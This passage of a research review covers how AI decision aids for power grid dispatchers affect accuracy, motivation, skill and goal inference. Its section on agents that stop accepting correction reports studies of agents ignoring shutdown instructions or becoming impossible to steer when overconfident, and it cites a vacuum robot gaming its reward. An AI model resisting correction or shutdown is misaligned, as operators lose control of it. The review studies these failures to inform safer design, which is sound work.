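To collect data, the researchers gave 142 people varied help, chosen largely at random, on 24 questions each. The algorithm then estimated a value for each action in each state. For every recorded answer, it moved the estimate a little towards

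reward + γ × (highest estimated value at the next question)

where γ sets how much future rewards count. The reward was

(1 − λ) × (correct now) + λ × (correct later, without help)

where each bracket is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For the accuracy policy, both λ and γ were 0, so only the current answer counted. For the learning policy, λ was 1 and γ was 0.99.

The policy optimised for accuracy mostly showed recommendations with explanations when the AI was right and withheld help when it was wrong. The policy optimised for learning withheld help less often. For people with low need for cognition, it favoured explanations without a recommendation, which left them to work out the answer. Its choices depended little on whether the AI was right, probably because the explanations contained true facts about exercise even when the recommendation was wrong.

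Buçinca and colleagues tested the policies in experiments with 316 and 964 people. In both, people with the accuracy policy made better decisions than those who always saw a recommendation and an explanation. In the first, people with high need for cognition got 75% right, while people alone got 59% and the AI got 71%. In the second, people with low need for cognition got 77% right, while the AI got 73%. The learning policy improved learning more than the accuracy policy did only in the first experiment, and only for people with low need for cognition; there was no difference in the second.

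The accuracy results depend on the policy knowing when the AI was wrong, which a real system would not know. With only two options, a system that knew this could recommend the other one. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption is unrealistic. An actual agent would have to use its own confidence, and would presumably improve accuracy less.

A control room would also need far more data. The 142 participants gave about 3,400 answers for 256 combinations of state and action, or roughly 13 per combination. Adding three more yes-or-no facts about the situation would leave fewer than two answers per combination. Learned policies therefore look more practical for frequent decisions, such as sorting alarms, than for rare grid failures.

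### Who should control the changes

Researchers call automation adaptive when the system decides to change how it helps, and adaptable when the operator decides. Johnson describes a 2012 experiment by Sauer and colleagues in which people who controlled the changes worked more actively and felt more confident, but neither arrangement clearly improved performance on the main task.

The argument against leaving every change to the operator is that asking for help takes attention when the operator has least to spare, and some people rarely ask. When Buçinca and colleagues put the AI's suggestion behind a button, people with high need for cognition clicked it 52% of the time, and those with low need for cognition 21% of the time. Some of those who didn't click may not have needed help, but an aid that waits for requests will reach some people much less than others.

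Operators can avoid much of this problem by making the choice in advance. LookOut let its users set the probabilities above which it would ask or act. A dispatcher could decide before a shift which messages may interrupt a switching operation and which simulations the agent may start without being asked. The agent would then adapt by itself during an emergency, but within limits the dispatcher chose when there was time to think.

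The agent's freedom to act should also depend on how easily the operator can undo a change. If the agent delays a minor message but keeps it in a visible list, the operator can easily reverse the delay. Taking over a switching sequence is harder to undo, so the agent should normally offer to do it and wait for an answer. When there is no time to ask, as with the relay that disconnected part of the Czech grid in seconds, engineers need to set the conditions for automatic action beforehand.

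The operator should be able to reverse any change with one quick action, and the agent should record when they do. If dispatchers keep bringing back alerts the agent hid, its threshold for showing them is probably too high.

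## Motivation, effort and skill

An aid can lower workload and still lead to worse decisions, because good decisions also depend on how hard the operator tries. Someone who sees no reason to think about a case may approve the agent's advice without reading it. Over time, an operator who rarely works without the aid may lose skills or fail to learn new ones. Researchers know less about these slow effects than about the accuracy of single decisions, since most experiments on decision aids consist of one session.

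### What people need from their work

Self-determination theory, a widely used psychological account of motivation, holds that people have three basic needs:

- Autonomy: having choices and initiating one's own actions.
- Competence: meeting suitable challenges and getting the results one wants.
- Relatedness: belonging and having relationships with other people.

According to self-determination theory, people are more likely to find work interesting for its own sake when it meets their needs for autonomy, competence and connection with others. The theory predicts that two equally accurate aids can affect motivation differently. If an agent simulates a dispatcher's own ideas, the dispatcher still directs the search, but if it presents one finished plan for approval, the dispatcher has little left to decide. Good advice helps operators get results, but it can also remove the challenge. Operators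 who put every question to an agent may also talk less to their colleagues.

Work design theory looks at how a job's tasks, relationships and responsibilities affect the people who do it. In Parker and Knight's SMART model, good work is stimulating, offers mastery and autonomy, connects people with others and makes tolerable demands. Under this model, an aid should improve a job if it reduces an excessive workload, but make the job worse if it does this by taking decisions away from the worker. But studies link too much autonomy, as well as too little, to lower motivation and well-being.

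*Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier case study of loan officers whose main job had become entering data into an AI system and telling applicants what it had decided. The officers began to manipulate the data to regain influence over the decisions. A manager who only counted how often they followed the AI would have missed the manipulation.

### Taking choices away

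Faas and colleagues tested how restricting choice affected 274 people who supervised a simulated delivery drone online. Each person watched ten 40-second videos in which the drone got into trouble, for example from strong wind or a low battery. They then had up to seven seconds to choose an action, such as flying higher or landing. The screen always showed six actions, but for some groups the AI greyed out all but four, two or one. In the first nine videos, exactly one action would save the drone, and the AI never greyed it out, so people with one available action only had to click it.

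As expected, the people with one action were faster and more accurate than every other group. They also felt less autonomous than every other group, and found the task less meaningful than people with two or six actions did. Estimates from the paper's statistical model, on a scale from 1 to 7, show that these differences grew during the experiment.

| | After the first video | After the ninth |
| --- | --- | --- |
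| Autonomy, one action | 4.31 | 4.17 |
| Autonomy, six actions | 4.76 | 5.05 |
| Meaningfulness, one action | 4.96 | 4.72 |
| Meaningfulness, six actions | 5.27 | 5.43 |

Having more than two actions to choose from did not clearly strengthen either feeling. An aid may therefore be able to rule out bad options without harming motivation, as long as it leaves the operator a choice. The researchers worry that employers could exploit this by offering choices that make no practical difference.

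The researchers assigned people to groups at random, so the restriction caused the differences in autonomy, meaningfulness and accuracy. But the gain in accuracy required an AI that was always right. An operator with only one available action cannot correct a wrong recommendation, so the team cannot be more accurate than the AI.

Among people who had a choice, each extra point of perceived autonomy was associated with about five percentage points more accuracy. Feeling autonomous may have helped them, but success may also have made them feel autonomous. They filled in the questionnaire after learning whether they had saved the drone, and one of its two autonomy items asked whether they could decide independently how to prevent crashes.

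Restricting people's choices did not change how much fun they said they had, which was the measure of motivation. They used the system for only about ten minutes, so the idea that restricting choice lowers motivation over months is still a prediction from theory.

### Overseeing an AI as a job

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held four workshops to ask psychologists and computer scientists what would make oversight worth doing. Participants first checked an AI's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes to check two exercises with 41 answers each, less than 15 seconds per answer.

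Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for mistakes where they thought the AI was weak, or to make sure that borderline students got a fair grade. Some focused on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. This may have kept them interested, but there is no reason to expect the AI's mistakes to be in those tests.

When designing their own interfaces, the participants wanted to have a clear role, understand how the AI reached its grades, contribute meaningfully to the result, and have contact with other overseers and the AI. The researchers combined these wishes with the SMART model into twelve design considerations. Workshops like these are good for finding out what frustrates people, but they can't show that a more satisfying job leads overseers to catch more errors.

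### Checking as a choice with costs

Even a motivated operator cannot check everything. Ignoring the risk that a check leads the operator to reject good advice, it is worth checking when

e × d × L > c

where e is the chance that the advice is wrong, d is the chance that a check finds and corrects the error, L is the loss from acting on wrong advice, and c is the cost of the check.

Suppose an agent is wrong 5% of the time, a check catches 80% of its errors, and each uncaught error wastes an hour of work. A check saves 0.05 × 0.8 × 60 = 2.4 minutes on average, so a two-minute check is worthwhile. If the agent improves until it is wrong only 1% of the time, the same check saves about half a minute, so a sensible operator stops checking.

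The final error rate is 1% in both cases. The weaker agent gives wrong advice 5% of the time and the operator misses a fifth of those errors, while the better agent is wrong 1% of the time and nobody catches its errors. The better agent saves two minutes per case but does not make the decisions more accurate. This may be worthwhile for routine work, but not where one error could black out a region, because L is then so large that checking is justified even when errors are rare.

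Operators may also weigh effort and loss differently from their employers, because operators do the checking while customers or patients may bear most of the loss. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) also reports that some decision-makers may prefer AI that doesn't show its reasoning when their money and morals are at stake.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this cost-benefit account in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). Across five studies, 731 people tried to find the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI. The difficulty of the task and of the explanation, and the money at stake, all affected how often people followed wrong advice. The account also fits Cohen and colleagues' experiment, in which explanations helped with verbal questions, where they were easier to check, but not with visual puzzles.

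Higher stakes have less effect when people don't realise they might be wrong. In the film-question experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, financial incentives made people consult the AI a little less, but they still followed a lot of wrong advice. PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* describes an experiment in which people who used AI scored higher than those who didn't but overestimated their scores, and a financial incentive did not correct this. A bonus raises L, but an operator who thinks e is close to zero still has little reason to check.

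The effort of thinking also varies between people. Checking feels less effortful to people with a high need for cognition, who may even enjoy it, and this may be why cognitive forcing helped them more in the food experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. An interface that depends on voluntary checking will probably protect some operators much better than others, so for high-stakes decisions it seems safer to make the check quick for everyone than to rely on operators being curious enough to do it.

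### Confidence after disagreement

Whether operators check or ask for advice also depends on how sure they are of their own view. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) cites earlier studies in which people asked for advice less often when they were confident in their own abilities. Advice can in turn change people's confidence, even when they reject the advice.

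*Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes an experiment with 440 people that Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld published in *Decision Support Systems* in August 2026. Participants talked briefly with another player and chose how much money to give that player. They also predicted how much the player had given them and rated their confidence in the prediction. They then saw an estimate labelled as AI-generated and made a final prediction. The researchers had set the estimate above or below the participant's first prediction, without analysing the conversation.

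Confidence fell after the advice, and it fell more among people who rejected it. Among people whose confidence closely matched their accuracy, 48% of those with low confidence moved towards the advice, compared with 14% of those with high confidence. Among people whose confidence matched their accuracy poorly, confidence made less difference to whether they took the advice.

The experiment had no group without advice, so some of the fall in confidence may have come from asking people to rate it twice. People who rejected the advice may have shown a larger fall because they started out more confident, as the 14% figure suggests. That would have given them further to fall, and unusually high ratings tend to be lower the next time anyway. An earlier conference paper, *Algorithm Aversion* (Soleimanof and Neufeld, 2025), likewise found that rejecting advice was more closely related to people's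 initial overconfidence than to their distrust of AI.

Losing some confidence can also be reasonable. Suppose a dispatcher is 80% sure that an alarm is real, and an agent with independent evidence, which is right 60% of the time, disagrees. The dispatcher's confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 73%

The dispatcher should therefore keep the same answer but be less confident in it. If the agent were right 80% of the time, the dispatcher's confidence should fall to 50%. The participants did not know how reliable the supposed AI was, so the experiment can't show whether they lost too much confidence.

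A fall in confidence would be more worrying if it continued after many disagreements in which the operator was right. In the heart-sound trial by Schlicker and colleagues, physicians became less sure of their unaided answers, although these stayed just as accurate. An operator who loses confidence in this way might stop overruling the agent. Telling operators afterwards which of their overrides were correct would be a simple way to prevent this.

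### Skills that people already have

Experienced people may do worse without an aid after getting used to it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, at four Polish centres where doctors examine the bowel with a camera. The detection rate is the share of examinations in which doctors find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

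In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen. It was on some days and off others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before it arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience.

| | Before AI arrived | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Examinations without AI | 795 | 648 |
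| Detection rate without AI | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Advanced adenomas per examination without AI | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Examinations with AI | None | 734 |
| Detection rate with AI | | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suspect that regular use of AI made the doctors less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they worked without it. Doctors with that much experience are unlikely to forget within three months what an adenoma looks like. If the AI caused the fall, reduced effort or attention explains it better than lost knowledge, although people usually call the result deskilling.

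But the AI may not have caused the fall. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity for people on their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier and their patients different. The analysis adjusted for patients' age and sex, but it couldn't adjust for every other difference. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests seasonal variation as another possible cause. The two centres that started with the highest rates had the largest falls, as one would expect if they had just had unusually good months.

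The detection rate with AI is also hard to explain. It was 25.3%, compared with 28.4% before AI was introduced, but it should have been at least as high as before if the AI helped doctors find growths and nothing else had changed. The difference could be due to chance, the doctors may have been less attentive even with the AI on, or something else may have lowered detection on all days.

A later trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

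| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Their rate was still higher afterwards than before, but this gain almost disappears once the analysis allows for which doctors did the examinations, because some with low rates did very few in the last phase. The experienced doctors showed no clear change, but their results are uncertain enough that the trial does not rule out a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

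Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors still had the AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss might therefore fade once people know they are working without the AI. This is only partly reassuring for a control room, because an agent that fails without warning suddenly leaves operators without the help they are used to, which is closer to the Polish doctors' situation.

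### Skills that people are still learning

Beginners have a different problem, since an aid may do the work that would have taught them the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They asked 52 mostly junior software developers to write two features using Trio, a programming library none of them knew. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the correct code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

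According to Anthropic, the developers with AI scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for those without it (p = 0.01). The developers with AI finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people need to supervise an AI that writes it. The developers without AI made more errors during the task and had to fix them, which was probably good practice.

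How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. Those who handed it all the coding averaged 39%, while those who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. Two people who had it write the code and then asked follow-up questions averaged 86%. These comparisons are only descriptive, as *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) also notes. The developers chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may have been more eager to learn from the start.

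Engineer's Codex, a software blog, objects that the quiz favoured the group without AI because it tested what that group had practised and left out code writing, where AI helps most. It also argues that a test taken right after a 35-minute task shows little about how people develop a skill. The second objection seems stronger, since nobody knows whether the gap would have lasted a month. As for the first, understanding code and finding its errors are reasonable things to test if people are going to supervise an AI.

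Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, varied the price of help instead. Their 124 participants solved puzzles in which they used five clues to put six objects in order. They worked alone for about 8 minutes, then for 20 minutes with their assigned level of help, then alone again. Each request revealed the correct position of one object and cost 0.1 of a point in one group and 0.18 in another (about 1.5 and 2.7 cents). A third group had no AI.

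| | Average requests | Gain in correct objects per minute | Time per puzzle at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | | 1.95 | 92 seconds |
| Expensive help | 3.33 | 1.66 | 87 seconds |
| Cheap help | 6.67 | 1.32 | 112 seconds |

All three groups ended up equally accurate, but the people given cheap help were slower. Because the researchers assigned the prices at random, this is evidence that easy access to help slowed learning, but it is weak evidence. The differences in requests and in gains were not statistically significant at the usual level, even in a one-sided test.

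The researchers also calculated what share of their time on a puzzle people spent before asking for help. People with a higher share improved more, while the number of requests was not related to improvement after controlling for initial ability. This suggests that people should try a problem before asking for help, but the finding is only a correlation, and people who learned faster may have needed help later.

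People also performed worse without AI than their results with it suggested. A manager who judges trainees by their results with an agent could therefore overestimate their skill, and find out only when the agent fails. Regular tests without the agent would give a better estimate and provide the kind of practice that Bainbridge recommended.

### Learning to work with an aid

People can also learn when to trust an aid and when to trust themselves, but most experiments give them little chance to learn this. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the 74 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. The typical study had one session, about 30 cases and no practice. Only 10 of the 74 gave participants the right answer after each case.

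The table shows how teams compared with their better member in standard deviations, where a positive number means that the team did better.

| | Team compared with its better member | 95% credible interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

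Feedback made the clearest difference when people also saw explanations. This is probably because an explanation gives people something to learn from, such as which signs the AI relies on, and feedback shows them when those signs are misleading. Without feedback, it is hard to tell a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer from an explanation of a right one.

No study in the set varied feedback within an experiment, so studies with feedback may have differed from those without it in other ways. The result for explanations with feedback is based on only 24 of the 370 effect sizes, and its interval includes zero. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly. In three studies with data on each case, they found that people learned to follow a more accurate AI only when they had useful signals to learn from.

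University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* describes two experiments in which 89 people received advice from seven artificial advisers that differed in accuracy and in how confident they sounded. People adapted to the advisers but still made less use of the advice than they could have.

Knowledge at Wharton's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do* describes a chess experiment in which some players received recommended moves and others received signals to slow down and think. Recommended moves improved the immediate decision more, but the signals also improved the moves that followed. In quiet periods, a grid agent could similarly point to an unusual reading and let the dispatcher work out the cause.

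Feedback is easy to give when the correct answer is soon known, for example when a crew inspects a sensor and finds it faulty. The agent could then show the operator's original answer, its own advice and the result side by side, so that the operator learns which kinds of alarm each of them tends to misjudge. Feedback is much harder to give when the operator rejects a plan, because nobody sees what the plan would have done. A simulator could run both options after the shift, but its results would be only as accurate as its model of the grid.

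## Working out what the operator is trying to achieve

An agent can give accurate advice at the right moment and still work towards the wrong result, because instructions leave out much of what people want. An operator's instruction is what they literally ask for, and their current goal is the result they hope to get from it. They also have lasting interests beyond the task, such as staying in practice and being able to account for their decisions. The organisation has its own objective as well.

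Suppose a Czech dispatcher on 4 July 2025 had told an agent to get the load on V208 below its limit.

| Objective | What might satisfy it | What that could cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction: get V208 below its limit | Switching V208 off, since a disconnected line carries no load | The area loses a line it needs |
| Current goal: relieve V208 and keep the area supplied | Finding the missing generation or rerouting power | Time, during which V208 may suffer damage |
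| Lasting interests: stay in practice and understand the decision | Working through the problem with the agent | More time |
| Organisation's objective: keep the whole network secure | Deliberately disconnecting some customers | The kind of blackout the dispatcher wants to prevent |

People often state their objectives badly even when they aren't rushed. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example of a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for cleaning up dirt. The robot maximizes its reward by repeatedly dumping and cleaning up the same dirt.

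An agent that finds a conflict between these objectives should point it out and let the operator choose, because the operator is responsible for the decision. But to notice the conflict, the agent needs an estimate of the goal behind the instruction.

### Inferring a goal from actions

Goal inference means estimating a person's goals from what they do and say. The usual method is Bayesian inference, in which the agent observes an action and shifts probability toward the goals that explain it better.

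P(goal | action) ∝ P(goal) × P(action | goal)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The agent calculates the product for every goal it is considering, then scales the results so that they add up to 100%. The last term requires a model of how people choose, and *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) uses the most common one:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(reliability × value of the action for that goal)

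Reliability describes how consistently the person picks the best action for their goal. At 0 they choose at random, and at very high values they almost never choose wrongly.

Suppose the agent considers two equally likely goals, protecting V208 and keeping the area supplied. The dispatcher can prepare to switch V208 off, which is worth 1 for protecting the line and 0 for keeping the area supplied. Or they can look for ways to leave it on, which is worth 0 for protecting the line and 1 for keeping the area supplied. If they prepare to switch it off, the probability that they want to protect the line is

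exp(reliability) / (exp(reliability) + 1)

This is 73% if reliability is 1 and 95% if it is 3. A second action that supports the same conclusion equally strongly raises the figures to 88% and 99.8%.

Suppose the dispatcher's reliability is normally 3 but falls to 1 at the end of a night shift, and the agent still assumes 3. After one action, the agent calculates a 5% chance that it has inferred the wrong goal, but the actual chance is 27%. After two actions that point to the same goal, it calculates a chance of about 1 in 400, but the actual chance is about 1 in 8. It also has little reason to ask the dispatcher, because it calculates that the goal is almost certain.

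A fall from 3 to 1 probably exaggerates the effect of one bad night. *Human risk taking and metabolic state* reports that a night without sleep made people's choices only slightly more random. *Sleep restriction increases reward sensitivity during sequential updating* also found that people chose more randomly after too little sleep, and cites similar results from people who had been awake for 51 hours. These were laboratory tasks, so the size of the effect in a control room is unknown.

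Time pressure may cause a different problem, because the formula treats errors as random but hurried people tend to fall back on habit. Their errors can then all suggest the same wrong goal, and the agent counts each one as further evidence for it. Lack of practice can also mislead the agent. In an example from *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), a robot infers the wrong goal because a person unfamiliar with the controls moves its arm badly.

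In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that software became much worse at inferring a simulated person's goals when it treated their short-sighted mistakes as random. Modeling the right kind of error often improved the inference, even if the software had the amount wrong.

Designers who are unsure how reliably people act on their goals should err toward assuming less reliability. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that overestimating reliability did much more harm than underestimating it. An agent that underestimates reliability stays unsure of the person's goal for longer than it needs to, but one that overestimates it can almost rule out the real goal after a single slip.

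Ghosal and colleagues estimated people's reliability by giving them four known goals and collecting five responses for each. The estimates helped even when people's errors were not random, probably because a lower estimate made the software more cautious. A grid company could do the same with operators on its training simulator, including at the end of a night shift. Relying on a language model's assumptions about people looks riskier. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* reports this bias in GPT-4o and other models of that generation, though newer models may differ.

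### Why uncertainty gives an agent reason to ask

In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed what researchers now call an assistance game. A person and an agent receive the same payoff, which depends on the person's objective, but only the person knows that objective. Both therefore benefit when the person reveals the objective and the agent learns it.

In one example, a person makes two office supplies, and an agent then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.53 to the person and a staple 0.47. If the person were working alone, they would make two paperclips, worth 1.06. But if they did this with the agent watching, it would learn only that they prefer paperclips and would make 90, worth 47.7. If the person instead makes one of each, they lose 0.06, but the agent learns that they value both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. People may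 therefore act differently when they know an agent is watching, and an agent that ignores this will misread them.

The same reasoning explains why an agent might accept correction. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), an agent can act, propose the action and wait for approval, or switch itself off. Suppose the action is worth 10 if it suits the dispatcher's goal and −20 if it does not, while doing nothing is worth 0.

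| Agent's estimate that the action suits the goal | Acts at once | Asks an operator who is always right | Asks an operator who is wrong 20% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 1.0 | 7.0 | 4.4 |
| 98% | 9.4 | 9.8 | 7.8 |

At 70%, asking is much better than acting, even if the operator sometimes makes mistakes. At 98%, asking gains only 0.4 with a perfect operator and loses 1.6 with a fallible one. Asking also takes the operator's time, which counts against it as in the interruption threshold. If that time is valued at 1, asking is worthwhile only in the first row.

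*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistance game with far too many possible goals to list. Its agent helped people build houses in the video game Minecraft without seeing the plans. In simulation, the agent built 26% of each house and reduced the builder's actions from 245 to 179. Real participants also needed fewer actions with it than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an agent that imitated a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. Participants were impressed that when they broke one or two wrong blocks, the agent broke other wrong ones.

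The standard model of human choice poorly predicted how people build houses in Minecraft. After three minutes, a simulated builder based on it had finished 79% of a house, while real people had finished 25%. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore trained their agent with a simulated builder that also drew on recordings of five real people. However, mistakes in Minecraft have minor consequences, and the plan for the house stays the same throughout.

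### When the agent stops accepting correction

The bottom row of the table shows how the argument for accepting correction can fail. An agent that is nearly certain of the goal and expects the operator to make mistakes will estimate that it does better by not asking. Not asking is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car shouldn't offer an off switch to a toddler travelling alone. But not asking is dangerous when the agent's certainty is misplaced, as with the tired dispatcher. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person is imperfectly rational, an agent will leave its off switch working only if it remains uncertain.

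Asking also fails when the agent's formula for what people value contains an error. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes an agent whose formula has a one-in-ten chance of containing a reversed sign. In 5% of cases, this leads the agent to ignore a shutdown instruction and cause a loss of 50. The average loss is therefore 2.5, more than the largest possible gain of 2. The agent's uncertainty about the person's objective doesn't extend to the part of the formula that is wrong.

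A fixed rule that makes the agent obey a shutdown instruction solves the problem in Carey's example only if the agent can't avoid the situation in which the rule applies. Similarly, the approval layer that Mylonas and colleagues placed outside their language model doesn't depend on the model's estimate of what the dispatcher wants, but it works only if every route to the action passes through it.

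*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that giving a person more information can sometimes make an agent defer to them less, though one might expect the opposite. A control room that gives its dispatchers better data should therefore check how the agent's behaviour changes.

Even an agent that responds to everything the person does may be impossible to correct. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) analyses a person and a robot who take turns adding blocks to a small tower. The person wants a shape that needs more blocks only at the side, but the robot suspects an L-shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. If the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the L-shape, it completes that shape whichever block the person adds. A block at the side fits both shapes and can't change the robot's guess, while a block on top makes it more confident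 in the L-shape.

Lazarski and Fisac's remedy is for the robot to treat the person's actions as deliberate signals. Someone who wanted the L-shape could have made that clear by adding a block on top, so adding one at the side must mean the other shape. But the person may not be signalling. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that a robot does worse when it wrongly assumes the person is teaching than when it takes a teaching person's actions literally. Lazarski and Fisac reply that their robot is easier to steer whether or not its assumption is accurate.

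Operators can also use words, unlike the person in the block task. If an operator explicitly rules out a goal, the agent should remove it from its list, rather than treat the command as more evidence, which it can discount when it is already confident.

### What happens when agents ask

Most agents still rarely ask users questions, and often ask about the wrong things. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users, who left some requirements out of their requests. Most omissions were in information tasks, but only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked a question in more than 5% of runs of those tasks (23.0% and 11.8%). Of the 609 questions agents asked across all models and tasks, only 24% were about something the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already said.

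Asking about the right thing did not guarantee success either. When an agent asked about a missing requirement in an information task, it eventually met that requirement in 10 of 33 cases (30%). Agents that received the original, complete request met the same requirements 61% of the time. Some of the failures came from the simulated users, whose answers contradicted the task 9% of the time.

Asking more questions does not reliably help. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model to ask about missing details in programming tasks. The model succeeded on 36.8% of tasks, about the same as GPT-5, while asking an average of 3.0 questions per task instead of 5.1. Extra questions often made no difference or lowered the success rate, because the answers added irrelevant information. *PACT* (2026) likewise found that robots that asked household users more questions were not always more accurate.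 *AM-Bench* (2026) estimated that answering the agents' questions would have raised their success rate by about three percentage points. How often agents asked also depended on the software that ran them, with an average rate of 26.6% for one program and between 8.5% and 10.7% for the others.

Models sometimes ask for too much clarification and sometimes too little. In *LHAW* (2026), which used long tasks with missing details, GPT-5.2 asked for more clarification than it needed in 38% of the trials where it asked anything, while Gemini models asked for too little in 31%. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) proposes that an agent should ask only when the answer is expected to reduce its uncertainty about the goal and improve what it does next. By that rule, if two plans begin with the same simulation, an agent should run the simulation before asking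 a dispatcher to choose between them.

Simulated users answer immediately and never lose track of their work, so these experiments count questions but don't measure the time people would spend on them. The experiments also can't show how answering questions affects a person's judgement. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this effect with 180 people and six everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock. Half of the participants answered two questions about their preferences before seeing each recommendation. Everyone saw three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement written on the screen.

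| | No questions | Two questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time spent reviewing the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted correct recommendations unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted wrong recommendations unchanged | 39% | 52% |

The questions made people more willing to accept both correct and wrong recommendations. The gap in acceptance between the two barely changed, from 22 points to 24. Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the recommendations now matched people's stated preferences. But people who had answered questions also felt less need to double-check, although their trust in the assistant did not differ reliably. The figures also overstate the time saved, because they leave out the time people spent answering.

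People were less likely to catch errors in the parts of the decision that the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60% of recommendations with an error there, compared with 43% when the error was elsewhere. For example, the assistant might ask whether someone wanted to install the lock themselves, respect the answer, and then choose a lock that would arrive a week too late. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people felt the matter was settled, or that a personalised answer looked more carefully considered, but their experiment can't separate these explanations.

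An agent could ask a power grid dispatcher whether to prefer switching or changes in generation, then produce a plan that follows the answer but uses old measurements. When it presents a plan, the agent should therefore separate the requirements it has checked from the preferences it has followed.

### Keeping a model of the user

An agent that remembers past work can avoid asking the same things again. *iPrefBench* (2026) distinguishes between details that a phone agent could infer from the user's history and details that only the user knows. Adding a step in which the agent had to ask for clarification made it complete more tasks but also ask more unnecessary questions.

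*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) describes a system that observes people's computer use and writes statements about them, each with a confidence level. An assistant then uses the statements to offer help. Participants readily accepted factual statements but were more conflicted about those that judged their values or skills. Some were pleased by suggestions they would not have thought to ask for. One participant proposed that the system check its uncertain guesses with the user.

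Operators worry partly about who else can read the agent's model of them. A record that a dispatcher prefers short messages is harmless, but one that they hesitate under pressure could affect their career. A dispatcher worried about this might act to look good to the agent, which would make its inferences less accurate. Operators should at least be able to read and correct what the agent has recorded. The record should also keep habits separate from goals, since a dispatcher who always tries switching first may do so because it is quick, not because they prefer it.

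### Goals that form during the work

*DiscoverLLM* (2026) argues that people often begin open-ended work without knowing exactly what they want, whereas goal inference usually assumes that they already have a goal for the agent to find. *Conversations in Space* (2026) reviews supporting research in which people worked out their aims by trying things and reacting to the results.

*DiscoverLLM* trains models with simulated users whose broad wishes become more specific as they see options or answer questions. Compared with the best alternatives, its models helped users discover about 10% more of what they wanted, in conversations that were 32% shorter. However, the simulated users had a complete set of wishes from the start, even if they couldn't express them yet. Real people may form new wishes during the conversation, and those wishes might depend on the options they see.

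Goals can also change in emergencies. The Czech dispatchers spent several minutes looking for a way to relieve line V208, then switched it off to prevent permanent damage. An agent that gave their early actions full weight might still have been trying to keep the line in service. An agent should give older actions less weight and check the goal again whenever the main options have failed.

### What behaviour cannot reveal

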